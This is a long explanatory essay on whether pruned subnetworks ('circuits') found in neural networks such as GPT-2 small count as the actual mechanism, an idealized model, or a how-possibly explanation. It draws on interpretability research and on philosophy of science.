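# When a Pruned Subnetwork Explains a Neural Network: Faithful Mechanism, Idealized Model or Mere Possibility

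## What a pruned subnetwork is and what it is supposed to explain

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. Around 2020, researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, began using pruning to explain networks. They pick one thing a network can do, switch off as much of the network as they can without losing that ability, and offer the remainder as an explanation of how the network does it. Much of the method's appeal is that the remainder is an unchanged piece of the original network.

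### The network as a graph

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 117 million weights. They stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the text. Finally, GPT-2 small assigns a score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

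GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most language models since. Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while an MLP transforms the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$, and $y_0$ is the input text in numerical form, then component $i$ computes

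$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}\right).$$

Because the input is a sum, we can separate its terms and list which earlier outputs go into each later component. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this makes the whole model a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another.

A subnetwork is what remains after a researcher switches off some of these nodes or edges, and the mask is the list of on/off choices. Some methods mask single neurons or single weights instead. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights, has about 3.9 million edges between its components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found a subnetwork with 1,041 of those edges that solved Boolean-logic problems with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.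 Researchers call a subnetwork a circuit when they offer it as the explanation of one specified behavior, as in this case.

### From a behavior to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, describes the field's common workflow. Researchers define a behavior with a dataset and a metric, then test which parts of the network matter to it. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the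 time.

The next step is to choose which parts of the graph to keep. Wang and colleagues did this largely by hand, working backward from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the activations along one route through the graph with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped, the route mattered. Conmy and colleagues automated a similar search in an algorithm called ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and deletes any whose removal changes the metric by less than a set threshold.

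The other approach is to learn the mask. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the weights and give each edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets a blend, $z\,y + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}$, of the true activation $y$ and a substitute $\tilde{y}$. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, adjusts all the $z$ values together so that the output stays close to the full model's while most of the values fall toward zero. A cutoff then rounds each value to 0 or 1. Adjusting the values together accounts for how edges interact, which an edge-by-edge search does poorly.

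Both approaches require a choice of ablation, meaning a decision about what "off" means, since later components still need some input in place of the missing signal. A researcher can replace the signal with zero, with its average over some set of inputs, or with its value on another specific input (often a version of the sentence with the names changed). Zero is the simplest choice but somewhat arbitrary, because later components may depend on the signal's usual level. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that averaging deletes the information that varies across the reference sentences and preserves whatever is constant. Here it preserves the information that some name comes next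 but deletes the information that "John" has already occurred twice.

Finally the researcher runs the subnetwork and compares its outputs with those of the full network. Agreement between the two is behavioral faithfulness. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over the chosen inputs $x$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} p_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{sub}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

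The sum runs over every token $y$ that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities on all those inputs, and it grows as the subnetwork assigns lower probability to tokens that are likely under the full network. For example, if the full network gave "Mary" a probability of 1 and the subnetwork gave each of the two names a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. On a version of the indirect-object task with 30 templates, Bhaskar and colleagues used a learned mask to remove 96.6% of the edges, and the resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.25. ACDC's circuit of the same size had a divergence of 0.92, which is higher than in the even-odds example.

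Researchers measure faithfulness in many ways besides KL divergence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it for two different goals. Some want to find the parts that make the network good at the task, while others want every part that affects the output, including those that make it worse. Mueller and colleagues score each goal separately, which seems right because the two goals can favor different circuits in the same network.

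### What the indirect-object circuit contains

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes form the main mechanism. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the last position in the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Negative name-mover heads make the correct answer less likely, so they belong in the circuit under the parts-that-matter goal but not under the parts-that-help goal. The last class, the backup name-movers, does little until someone knocks out the ordinary name-movers, and then takes over their role.

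With the other heads held at their average outputs, the circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. That percentage depends heavily on the ablation; Miller and colleagues got values above 100% and below zero with other reasonable choices. Wang and colleagues count the circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. This understates the circuit's size because it leaves out the MLPs, the embeddings that encode the input, and the normalization steps between layers, none of which they ablated when testing the circuit. When they switched off every MLP after the first layer in a separate check, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads depend on components outside the count.

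A mask also leaves the components it keeps unlabeled. Researchers needed further experiments to name the seven classes, such as testing whether a supposed name-mover copies whatever name it attends to. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat this labeling as a separate step, in which researchers repeatedly guess what a component does and design a custom test of the guess. Automated methods such as ACDC only find the subgraph. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that researchers have picked tasks that are easy to define and study, so the successes overstate how well the method would work on an arbitrary behavior.

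GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but its indirect-object circuit remains a standard test. The indirect-object task is one of the four in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues used it as their main case in 2026.

### Minimality and completeness

A good circuit must do more than match the full network's outputs, because the full network matches itself perfectly and nobody would call it an explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria, which later work has mostly kept. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is necessary for the behavior. It is complete if nothing outside it contributes to the behavior.

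Completeness is the harder one to see. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the same answer and gives that answer if either of them produces it. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful, and it would still leave out half of what the network does. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and check whether the two still behave alike. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

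$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|,$$

and it should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. In the two-route example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with a working second route, so the score is large.

There are too many sets to test them all. The sets that Wang and colleagues drew at random, or by removing one class of heads at a time, gave small scores, but a search for the worst case found sets with scores as high as 3.09, most of the model's original 3.56. They reported that their circuit therefore failed its hardest completeness test. It did better on minimality, since each head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score in some setting. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, against 0.46 for the larger circuit, so selecting by faithfulness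 alone would have favored it, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use a test of completeness that takes less computation: they remove the circuit and check that the rest of the network fails at the task. This test is easier to pass. If two routes share a single link and the circuit contains that link, the rest of the network will fail even if the circuit omits most of one route. But gradient descent can optimize for this test. Their method, DiscoGP, trains a mask on a weighted sum of three aims: the subnetwork should reproduce the full model's answers, the remainder should do no better than guessing, and the subnetwork should be small. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that process sound.

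### Why the weights stay frozen

When engineers prune a network for compression, they usually continue training the remaining weights, which is called fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy. They can do this because a compressed model has to perform well but doesn't have to work the same way as the original. Researchers who prune to explain a network instead follow the no-retraining constraint, which means they choose only the mask and leave the kept weights exactly as they were.

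One origin of the rule is a worry about probes. To find out whether a language model represents grammar, researchers used to train a small classifier, the probe, on the model's activations and see whether it could predict, say, which word in a sentence depends on which. Success proved less than it appeared to, because the probe might have learned the task by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed to subtract instead of add. They searched for a subnetwork of the language model BERT that already did the task, and they ran the same search on a copy of BERT with its weights reset to random numbers. A good method should succeed on the trained model and fail on the random one. On word dependencies their scores (out of 100) were:

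| Method | Trained BERT | Fully reset BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork, weights frozen | 86.9 | 39.8 |
| Added probe | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 89.9 | 74.5 |

The bottom row is the best argument for the constraint. When the weights can change, even a network with random weights reaches 74.5, so a high score no longer shows what the network contained beforehand. The case is imperfect, because on part-of-speech tagging the frozen subnetwork did slightly better than the probe on the random model too (71.5 against 69.2), and Cao and colleagues still trained a small output layer on top of the frozen weights.

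Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) adopted the same rule in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, which asks whether networks develop separate modules for separate functions. In one experiment, they trained a network to compute two independent sums, froze it, and learned a mask for the first sum only. The remaining subnetwork got the first sum right every time and the second 1% of the time. When they inverted the mask to keep only the discarded weights, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum and rose to 94% on the second. They required masks to keep or delete each weight without rescaling it, because rescaled weights might compute a different function from the one the network had learned.

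Both studies keep the trained weights fixed so that what the subnetwork computes can be attributed to the trained network. If the weights are unchanged, that computation was in some sense already available in the network, although searching for a mask is itself a kind of training.

The practice has lasted, with small departures. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then froze the models and learned masks over them for 20 small code-completion tasks. One circuit, which closes a string with the matching type of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For another, which counts nested brackets, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. This is the operation Csordás and colleagues ruled out,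 and Gao and colleagues say it calls for caution.

### Patched circuits and subnetworks that work alone

The word "circuit" refers to two different experimental objects. In the work of Wang, Conmy and Bhaskar, the circuit runs inside the full network, and the output of every part outside the circuit is replaced with either an average or the activation from another sentence. In DiscoGP, the parts outside the circuit contribute nothing, so the subnetwork has to do the task alone. Yu and colleagues later called this standalone kind a sheaf.

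When Yu and colleagues ran ACDC's indirect-object circuit without any patched-in values, it chose the correct name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. DiscoGP's subnetwork, with a similar share of the edges (about 2%), scored 100%. Their explanation is that patched-in values carry a lot of information. On this task, the activations from an altered sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction.

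They conclude that tests with patched-in values are too lenient. That is fair if the claim is that the circuit suffices for the task. But Wang and colleagues were looking only for the parts that pick the right name once the context already calls for a name, and patching the background is a reasonable way to hold that context fixed. The two experiments test different claims, so neither corrects the other, and anyone who reports that a circuit "performs the task" needs to say which one they ran.

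### Same outputs or same steps

"Faithful" is ambiguous in a second, more important way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. KL divergence and the 87% figure measure fidelity, or behavioral faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the subnetwork reaches the output by the same steps as the full network, and none of the formulas above measures it directly.

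A table of sums and an adding machine give the same answers by different means. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that to infer faithfulness to a model's reasoning from faithfulness to its outputs, a researcher has to assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Interpretability researchers know this assumption is unreliable. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that a circuit can match the full model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation. A pruned subnetwork has a stronger claim to faithfulness than an arbitrary imitation because it shares its weights with the original, but how much stronger is a large part of the dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

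Philosophers of science have terms for explanations that fall short of a full, accurate account. Abstraction leaves a factor out of a description without saying anything false about it, as a road map leaves out the hills. Idealization deliberately misdescribes a system, as when a physics textbook treats a plane as frictionless. A minimal model is a very simple model said to explain because it shares a class of behavior with many systems that differ in detail. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, such as a burglar getting in through a window, while a how-actually explanation describes how it did come about.

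The indirect-object circuit could plausibly fit under several of these headings. If the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small do not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", leaving them out is harmless abstraction. But Wang and colleagues also fixed those heads at average values that the heads do not normally take, which looks more like idealization. And a mask that gradient descent selected for giving the right answers might do the task in a way that the intact network never does. So when a researcher prunes a network without changing the remaining weights, and the pruned network still shows the behavior, is it the mechanism that the original network uses, an idealized model of that mechanism, a minimal model of many networks, or only proof that the task could be done that way?

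## The view that the subnetwork is the mechanism the network uses

The simplest answer is that a good circuit is the mechanism the network uses. On this view, the 12 nodes that Gao and colleagues kept for closing strings are the parts that close strings in the full model, by the same steps, and the mask removed only parts that did other things. The circuit would then be a how-actually explanation.

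The no-retraining constraint gives this view some support, because every part of the subnetwork already belongs to the original network. Defenders of the view still have to show that those parts do the same things when the rest of the network is running.

### What mechanists ask of an explanation

The standard for such claims comes from the new mechanists, philosophers of science who think that biology and neuroscience mostly explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organized. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) starts from the fact that a model can predict well without explaining anything. For example, a machine built from Tinkertoys can play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but its gears don't explain how people play.

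Craver's main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equation reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold. One factor in it, $m^3h$, describes how easily sodium ions cross the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured sodium crossing when three particles are in place, each with probability $m$, and a fourth is not in the way, with probability $h$. But they wrote that the equation's success was no evidence for this picture, since equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. Craver calls the picture a how-possibly sketch at most. Biologists reached a how-actually explanation over the following decades by isolating and sequencing the proteins that form channels in the membrane and learning how they open and close. Similarly, matching the full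 model's outputs does not by itself show that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this point into the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. A model explains only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those components. A pruned subnetwork's components are all components of the full network, but it takes evidence to show that the causal relations between them are the same in both. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, this means showing that the S-inhibition heads influence the name-mover heads in the intact model just as they do in the pruned one.

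Ross, a critic of this position, writes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* that Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Craver grants that a complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human readers, and that models usually leave out details that make no difference under the conditions of interest. Pruning is therefore compatible with the demand for relevant detail if the pruned parts make no difference under those conditions.

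Craver takes his account of causes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Woodward's account also measures the depth of an explanation by how many questions it can answer about what would have happened under other conditions. Mechanists disagree about what causation is, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, but Woodward's account suits neural networks well because a researcher can set any activation to any value and repeat the run exactly.

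Craver uses a two-way test, which he later named mutual manipulability, to decide which parts belong to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behavior of the whole, and changing the behavior of the whole should change what the part does. For example, blocking a nerve cell's sodium channels alters its pulse, and setting off a pulse by injecting current alters the channels. A one-way test would include parts that don't belong. Removing a calculator's battery stops it from adding, but typing in a different sum doesn't change the battery, so the battery is not part of how the calculator adds.

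In a network, Craver's test means ablating a component of the otherwise intact model to see how the output changes, and changing the input to see how the component responds. Learning a mask instead deletes everything except the component and its partners, which shows that they are enough for the task when the rest of the network is held at artificial values. Craver also requires that a part be plausible in the circumstances, meaning that it doesn't exist only under contrived laboratory conditions. Running a network with most of it frozen at its average is a contrived condition, so researchers also have to examine the intact network.

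### An explanation to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this standard to neural networks almost unchanged. They define an explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that refers to real entities in the model and describes an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. It must also be testable and concern the network itself, not the software around it. They contrast such explanations with those that help people predict a system using idealizations, which may not correspond to anything inside it.

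They also claim that such an explanation has something definite to match, because a network that generalizes already contains an explanation of its own behavior, namely the computations over learned representations that lead from its inputs to its outputs. They call the ideal statement of this the ur-explanation, from the German prefix for "original", and they think the researcher's job is to extract it. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness on a given set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ it assigns to each layer $i$ match the model's own activations $x_i$. They distinguish this from behavioral faithfulness.

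Explanatory faithfulness is thus a version of mechanistic faithfulness that researchers can measure. Measuring it is unusually easy for a pruned subnetwork, because the subnetwork produces its own activations. A researcher can run the subnetwork and the full network on the same text and compare the activations of each kept node. The ablated nodes will not match, because the researcher has overwritten them. Few circuit papers report this comparison, although it tests the view much more directly than the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs does.

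To argue that ur-explanations exist, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a defense of scientific realism by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. By analogy, a network that predicts well on new inputs has probably learned real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

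How strongly a subnetwork's success supports this view depends on the kind of success. Hodgkin and Huxley's equation was a great success, even though its particles did not exist. If gradient descent picked a mask because it reproduces the right outputs, the mask will reproduce them whether or not it isolates the mechanism, so there is no coincidence to explain. Success on activations and interventions that were not used to select the mask is much better evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but researchers still have to recognize it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), opens with two published accounts of how the same model solves an algorithmic task, which both appeared valid but contradict each other.

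### Swapping activations to compare steps

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is one formal test of whether a network follows a proposed set of steps. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, called the high-level model, and sorts the network's neurons into groups, one for each variable in the model. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarize the requirement, interventions on the groups must correspond systematically to interventions on the variables. The usual intervention is an interchange, in which the researcher copies a group's activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

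Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher believes that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. A different network might add $b$ and $c$ first. Both give the right total, so comparing their outputs on ordinary inputs cannot tell them apart. To test her belief, the researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), with the total 6, and a source input, (4, 5, 9), with the total 18. She runs the network on the source, records the activations of the neurons she believes hold $a+b$, and copies them into a run on the base. If she is right, those neurons now carry 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base's 3, and the output is 12. If they hold $b+c$ instead, they carry 5 + 9 = 14, the network adds the base's 1, and the output is 15. If they don't affect the output, it stays at 6.

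In general, for a network $N$, a high-level model $H$, and neurons $Z$ that supposedly hold the variable $S$, the test is whether

$$N\big(x;\ Z \leftarrow Z(x')\big) = H\big(x;\ S \leftarrow S(x')\big)$$

for every base input $x$ and source input $x'$. The arrow means "replace with the value from the other run". In practice researchers sample pairs and report how often the equation holds.

The subnetwork can serve as $H$. The researcher then makes the same swap at the same node in the pruned and the full network, and checks whether the two outputs change together. Wang and colleagues' completeness test works this way, except that it removes parts instead of swapping activations. The indirect-object circuit did badly on the worst cases, so by this standard it is at best a part of GPT-2 small's mechanism.

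Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation mostly by making swaps that should not affect performance if the explanation is right. As Gao and colleagues describe it, if the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, a researcher must be able to exchange them without harming performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, the researcher must be able to give the node any value it takes on the training data. For example, if an explanation claims that a neuron records only whether a string opened with a double quotation mark, then the neuron's value from one double-quoted string should work equally well in any other, however different the strings are. If performance drops, the neuron was carrying other information that the network needed.

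### The best case so far

Both tests are hard to pass in ordinary networks, where each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to have many functions, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built sparse models. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

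In each of their tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways. Each node they can mask is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They held every deleted node at its average over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

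The researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the pruning settings. After fixing the mask, they also fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The kept weights stay frozen, but the scale and shift are fitted to the task and are not part of the original network.

The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts its training text equally well. The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe completely. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either type, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever the match is strong. In a head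 much later in the network, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, so at the end of the string the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

Gao and colleagues' evidence covers both directions of Craver's test. The two inputs in each pair differ only in the opening quotation mark, and the second neuron changes sign with it. Another node in the circuit keeps its meaning across the training data: it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose that example because it was clean and say other nodes are less tidy. In the other direction, performance on the tasks collapsed when they ablated the circuits' nodes and left everything else running. This necessity test matters a great deal for the view because it takes place in the nearly intact network, and a subnetwork that could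 do the task but was not normally used would fail it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the exact connections in the string-closing circuit as both sufficient and necessary. However, the paper it summarizes tests necessity by deleting nodes. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Deleting these nodes cuts all 41, so the test shows that the task depends on the nodes but is weaker evidence about whether it depends on those 9 connections.

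### A failure predicted from a circuit

The bracket-counting task provides a different kind of evidence. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted, one channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over the text so far, and the average serves as a measure of nesting depth. A later head applies a threshold, and the model writes two brackets when the average exceeds it.

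An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it falls as the list gets longer. If 2 of the first 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, but it drops to 0.05 if the list reaches 40 tokens without another. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full, unpruned model did. The error tracked the strength of the channel that carries the average. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, and adding such a comment made the model write two brackets where one was correct.

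This is what Woodward and Craver want from an explanation. It answers a question about conditions outside the original data, and the answer is surprising, since a correct bracket counter would not make these mistakes. If the mask had merely found some way to do the task, there would be little reason to expect the intact network to share its peculiar weaknesses. But dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this to show that the weakness is not a quirk of sparse models, which seems right, but it also means that a network may not need this circuit to fail this way. The link between the error and the one channel is therefore better evidence that the network uses the circuit than the error alone.

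### Averages and hand adjustments

Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits pass causal scrubbing. They write that full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some variant of it. Replacing nodes with their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with arbitrary values from the training data, and in early experiments they found the stricter test much harder to pass. To check the requirement about equivalent values, they forced each node to take only two values, on or off. Some circuits still worked and others did not, partly because certain nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, as the bracket-depth channel does.

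They defend using averages against Chan and colleagues' objections. Average values can put a network into states it never reaches by itself, but they argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that strange states should hurt performance much more often than help it. Averages can also make the results erratic, but they expect this to make circuits look worse, not better. They concede that averaging may remove variation the model needs, and they rely on the necessity test to make this less likely. The argument about strange states would be convincing for a mask chosen at random, but a learned mask comes from a search for whatever lowers the loss, so if freezing some node at its average happens to help, the search will tend to find it.

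Gao and colleagues have a stronger case against the other common choice, copying values from a paired input. In the task about sets and text, both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so the copied values already contain the right name, and the part of the circuit that carries it to the end of the text never shows up as important. Averages over the training data remove the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, copied values gave good scores much more easily, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

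The manual adjustments raise a different problem. In the full model, two successive attention layers write the bracket depth to the same channel, and the second seems to amplify the first. Gao and colleagues deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first to compensate. They justified this with an experiment on general text, in which removing the second contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the first raised it by only 0.0007. They also rescaled another channel so that they could drop the last MLP, and ran a similar check. In both cases, the replacement caused about a fifth of the increase in loss that removal alone did, so the deleted parts are approximately, but not exactly, redundant.

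This is awkward for a how-actually explanation, because the network computes the bracket depth twice, while the diagram shows it once, at a strength that the original channel does not have. The description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with 1,217 connections between them, compared with 283 for the six channels it includes. The best predictions thus came from a circuit that Gao and colleagues had altered by hand.

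### What the view must show to win

Showing that a subnetwork is the mechanism requires results from the intact network. The kept nodes should have nearly the same activations whether or not the rest of the network is running, though a critical replication has questioned whether they do in circuits of this kind. Swapping a node's activation should change the full network's output as it changes the circuit's. Any part that affects the behavior should appear in the explanation. There should also be a result that a rival circuit with the same outputs would have predicted wrongly. Hodgkin and Huxley did not endorse their own picture because they lacked such a result.

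The string-closing circuit comes closest to being the mechanism its network uses. It is one of three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. They explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable, only partly. All three come from purpose-built sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and work on linking them to existing dense models through trained "bridges" is still preliminary. However, the view does not have to hold for every circuit. A subnetwork with nine edges could be the mechanism a sparse model uses even if the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small is not the mechanism that model uses.

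## The view that the subnetwork is an idealized model and explains as one

A circuit that fails the mechanists' tests may still explain something. Physicists use the ideal gas law to explain why pressure rises in a sealed container as it heats up, although the law describes a gas whose molecules never attract or repel each other, and no such gas exists. The indirect-object circuit may be a similar idealization of GPT-2 small. It falsely treats 118 attention heads as sending the same average signal whatever the names are, yet it may correctly explain why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

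Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic interpretability from explanations that rely on idealizations. Many philosophers of science would find this too strict, because some of the best explanations in physics and biology contain deliberate falsehoods. To apply these philosophers' accounts of explanation to a circuit, we have to work out which falsehoods the circuit contains and whether they matter.

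### Reasons to distort

Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), sorts idealizations largely by the scientist's reason for distorting. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify because the accurate calculation is too hard for now, and they expect to restore the missing detail as computers and mathematics improve. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the main factors that give rise to the phenomenon. In multiple-models idealization, they build several models with conflicting assumptions because no single model can do everything they want, as when chemists use two incompatible models of the bonds between atoms. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each type has its own justification. Calling a circuit an idealization without saying which type therefore doesn't explain why its falsehoods are acceptable.

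Pruning fits the minimalist type best, since researchers look for the smallest subnetwork that keeps the behavior. (The minimal models of Batterman and Rice, despite the similar name, explain what many systems have in common.) The Galilean justification fits less well, because anyone can already run GPT-2 small exactly. People can't comprehend the calculation, and faster computers won't change that. The multiple-models justification would suit a researcher who keeps one circuit of the parts that help the model and another of all the parts that affect it. Mueller and colleagues score these two goals separately.

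### Which falsehoods do no harm

Michael Strevens proposed an exact test for minimalist idealization in his book *Depth* (2008). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, he starts from a detailed list of the causal influences on an event, written as premises from which the event follows. He then removes every premise the conclusion doesn't need, or replaces it with a weaker one that still suffices. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. When a rock breaks a window, for example, the rock's exact mass and speed affect how the glass shatters, but many other masses and speeds would also have shattered it, so the explanation leaves out the exact figures.

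On this account, an idealization is a false statement about a factor that is not a difference-maker. It leaves the explanation intact and marks the factor as irrelevant. By setting the forces between gas molecules to zero, a physicist conspicuously tells the reader that they barely affect the pressure. Physicists can check this claim because, as Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*, they can derive a more accurate gas equation with as many correction terms as they like, and the added terms become vanishingly small where the ideal law works. At high pressure the ideal law fails, and physicists use a different one.

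In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Angela Potochnik defends a more permissive view, which she set out in a 2017 book. She allows scientists to distort real difference-makers that are incidental to the pattern the scientists want to understand. For example, biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Potochnik rejects this assumption in an account of what drift did, but accepts it in an account of what natural selection did, even if drift also influenced the outcome, as long as drift did not swamp selection. Her criterion is that a statement's departure from the truth must be insignificant, given the statement's role in the model and the model's purpose.

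In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik adds that idealizations help people understand because they are false, since an accurate treatment would obscure the pattern with detail. Her opponents, Strevens among them, think explanations still have to be true or nearly true and that idealizations contribute in some other way. The two sides partly agree, because Potochnik also requires some accuracy and her opponents accept that idealizations are useful.

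Under Strevens's test, a researcher may not freeze a part of a circuit that she knows contributes to the behavior, but under Potochnik's she may for some purposes. For example, Wang and colleagues tried a smaller indirect-object circuit without the backup and negative heads. Potochnik could accept it as an account of how the model usually finds the right name. But it would be a poor guide to what happens when someone knocks out the name-movers, because it lacks their backups.

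### Omission and distortion in pruning

Philosophers also disagree about how much an explanation may leave out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Bechtel hold that a description of a mechanism can be abstract, whereas Craver demands the relevant detail. Craver and Kaplan replied to critics of that demand in 2020. If an explanation must include all the relevant detail, leaving some out is a defect in itself, and the line between omitting and distorting matters less.

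The distinction between a partial description and a false one is still worth making. A circuit diagram that omits a contributing attention head is only partial, but it becomes false when a researcher calls the circuit complete.

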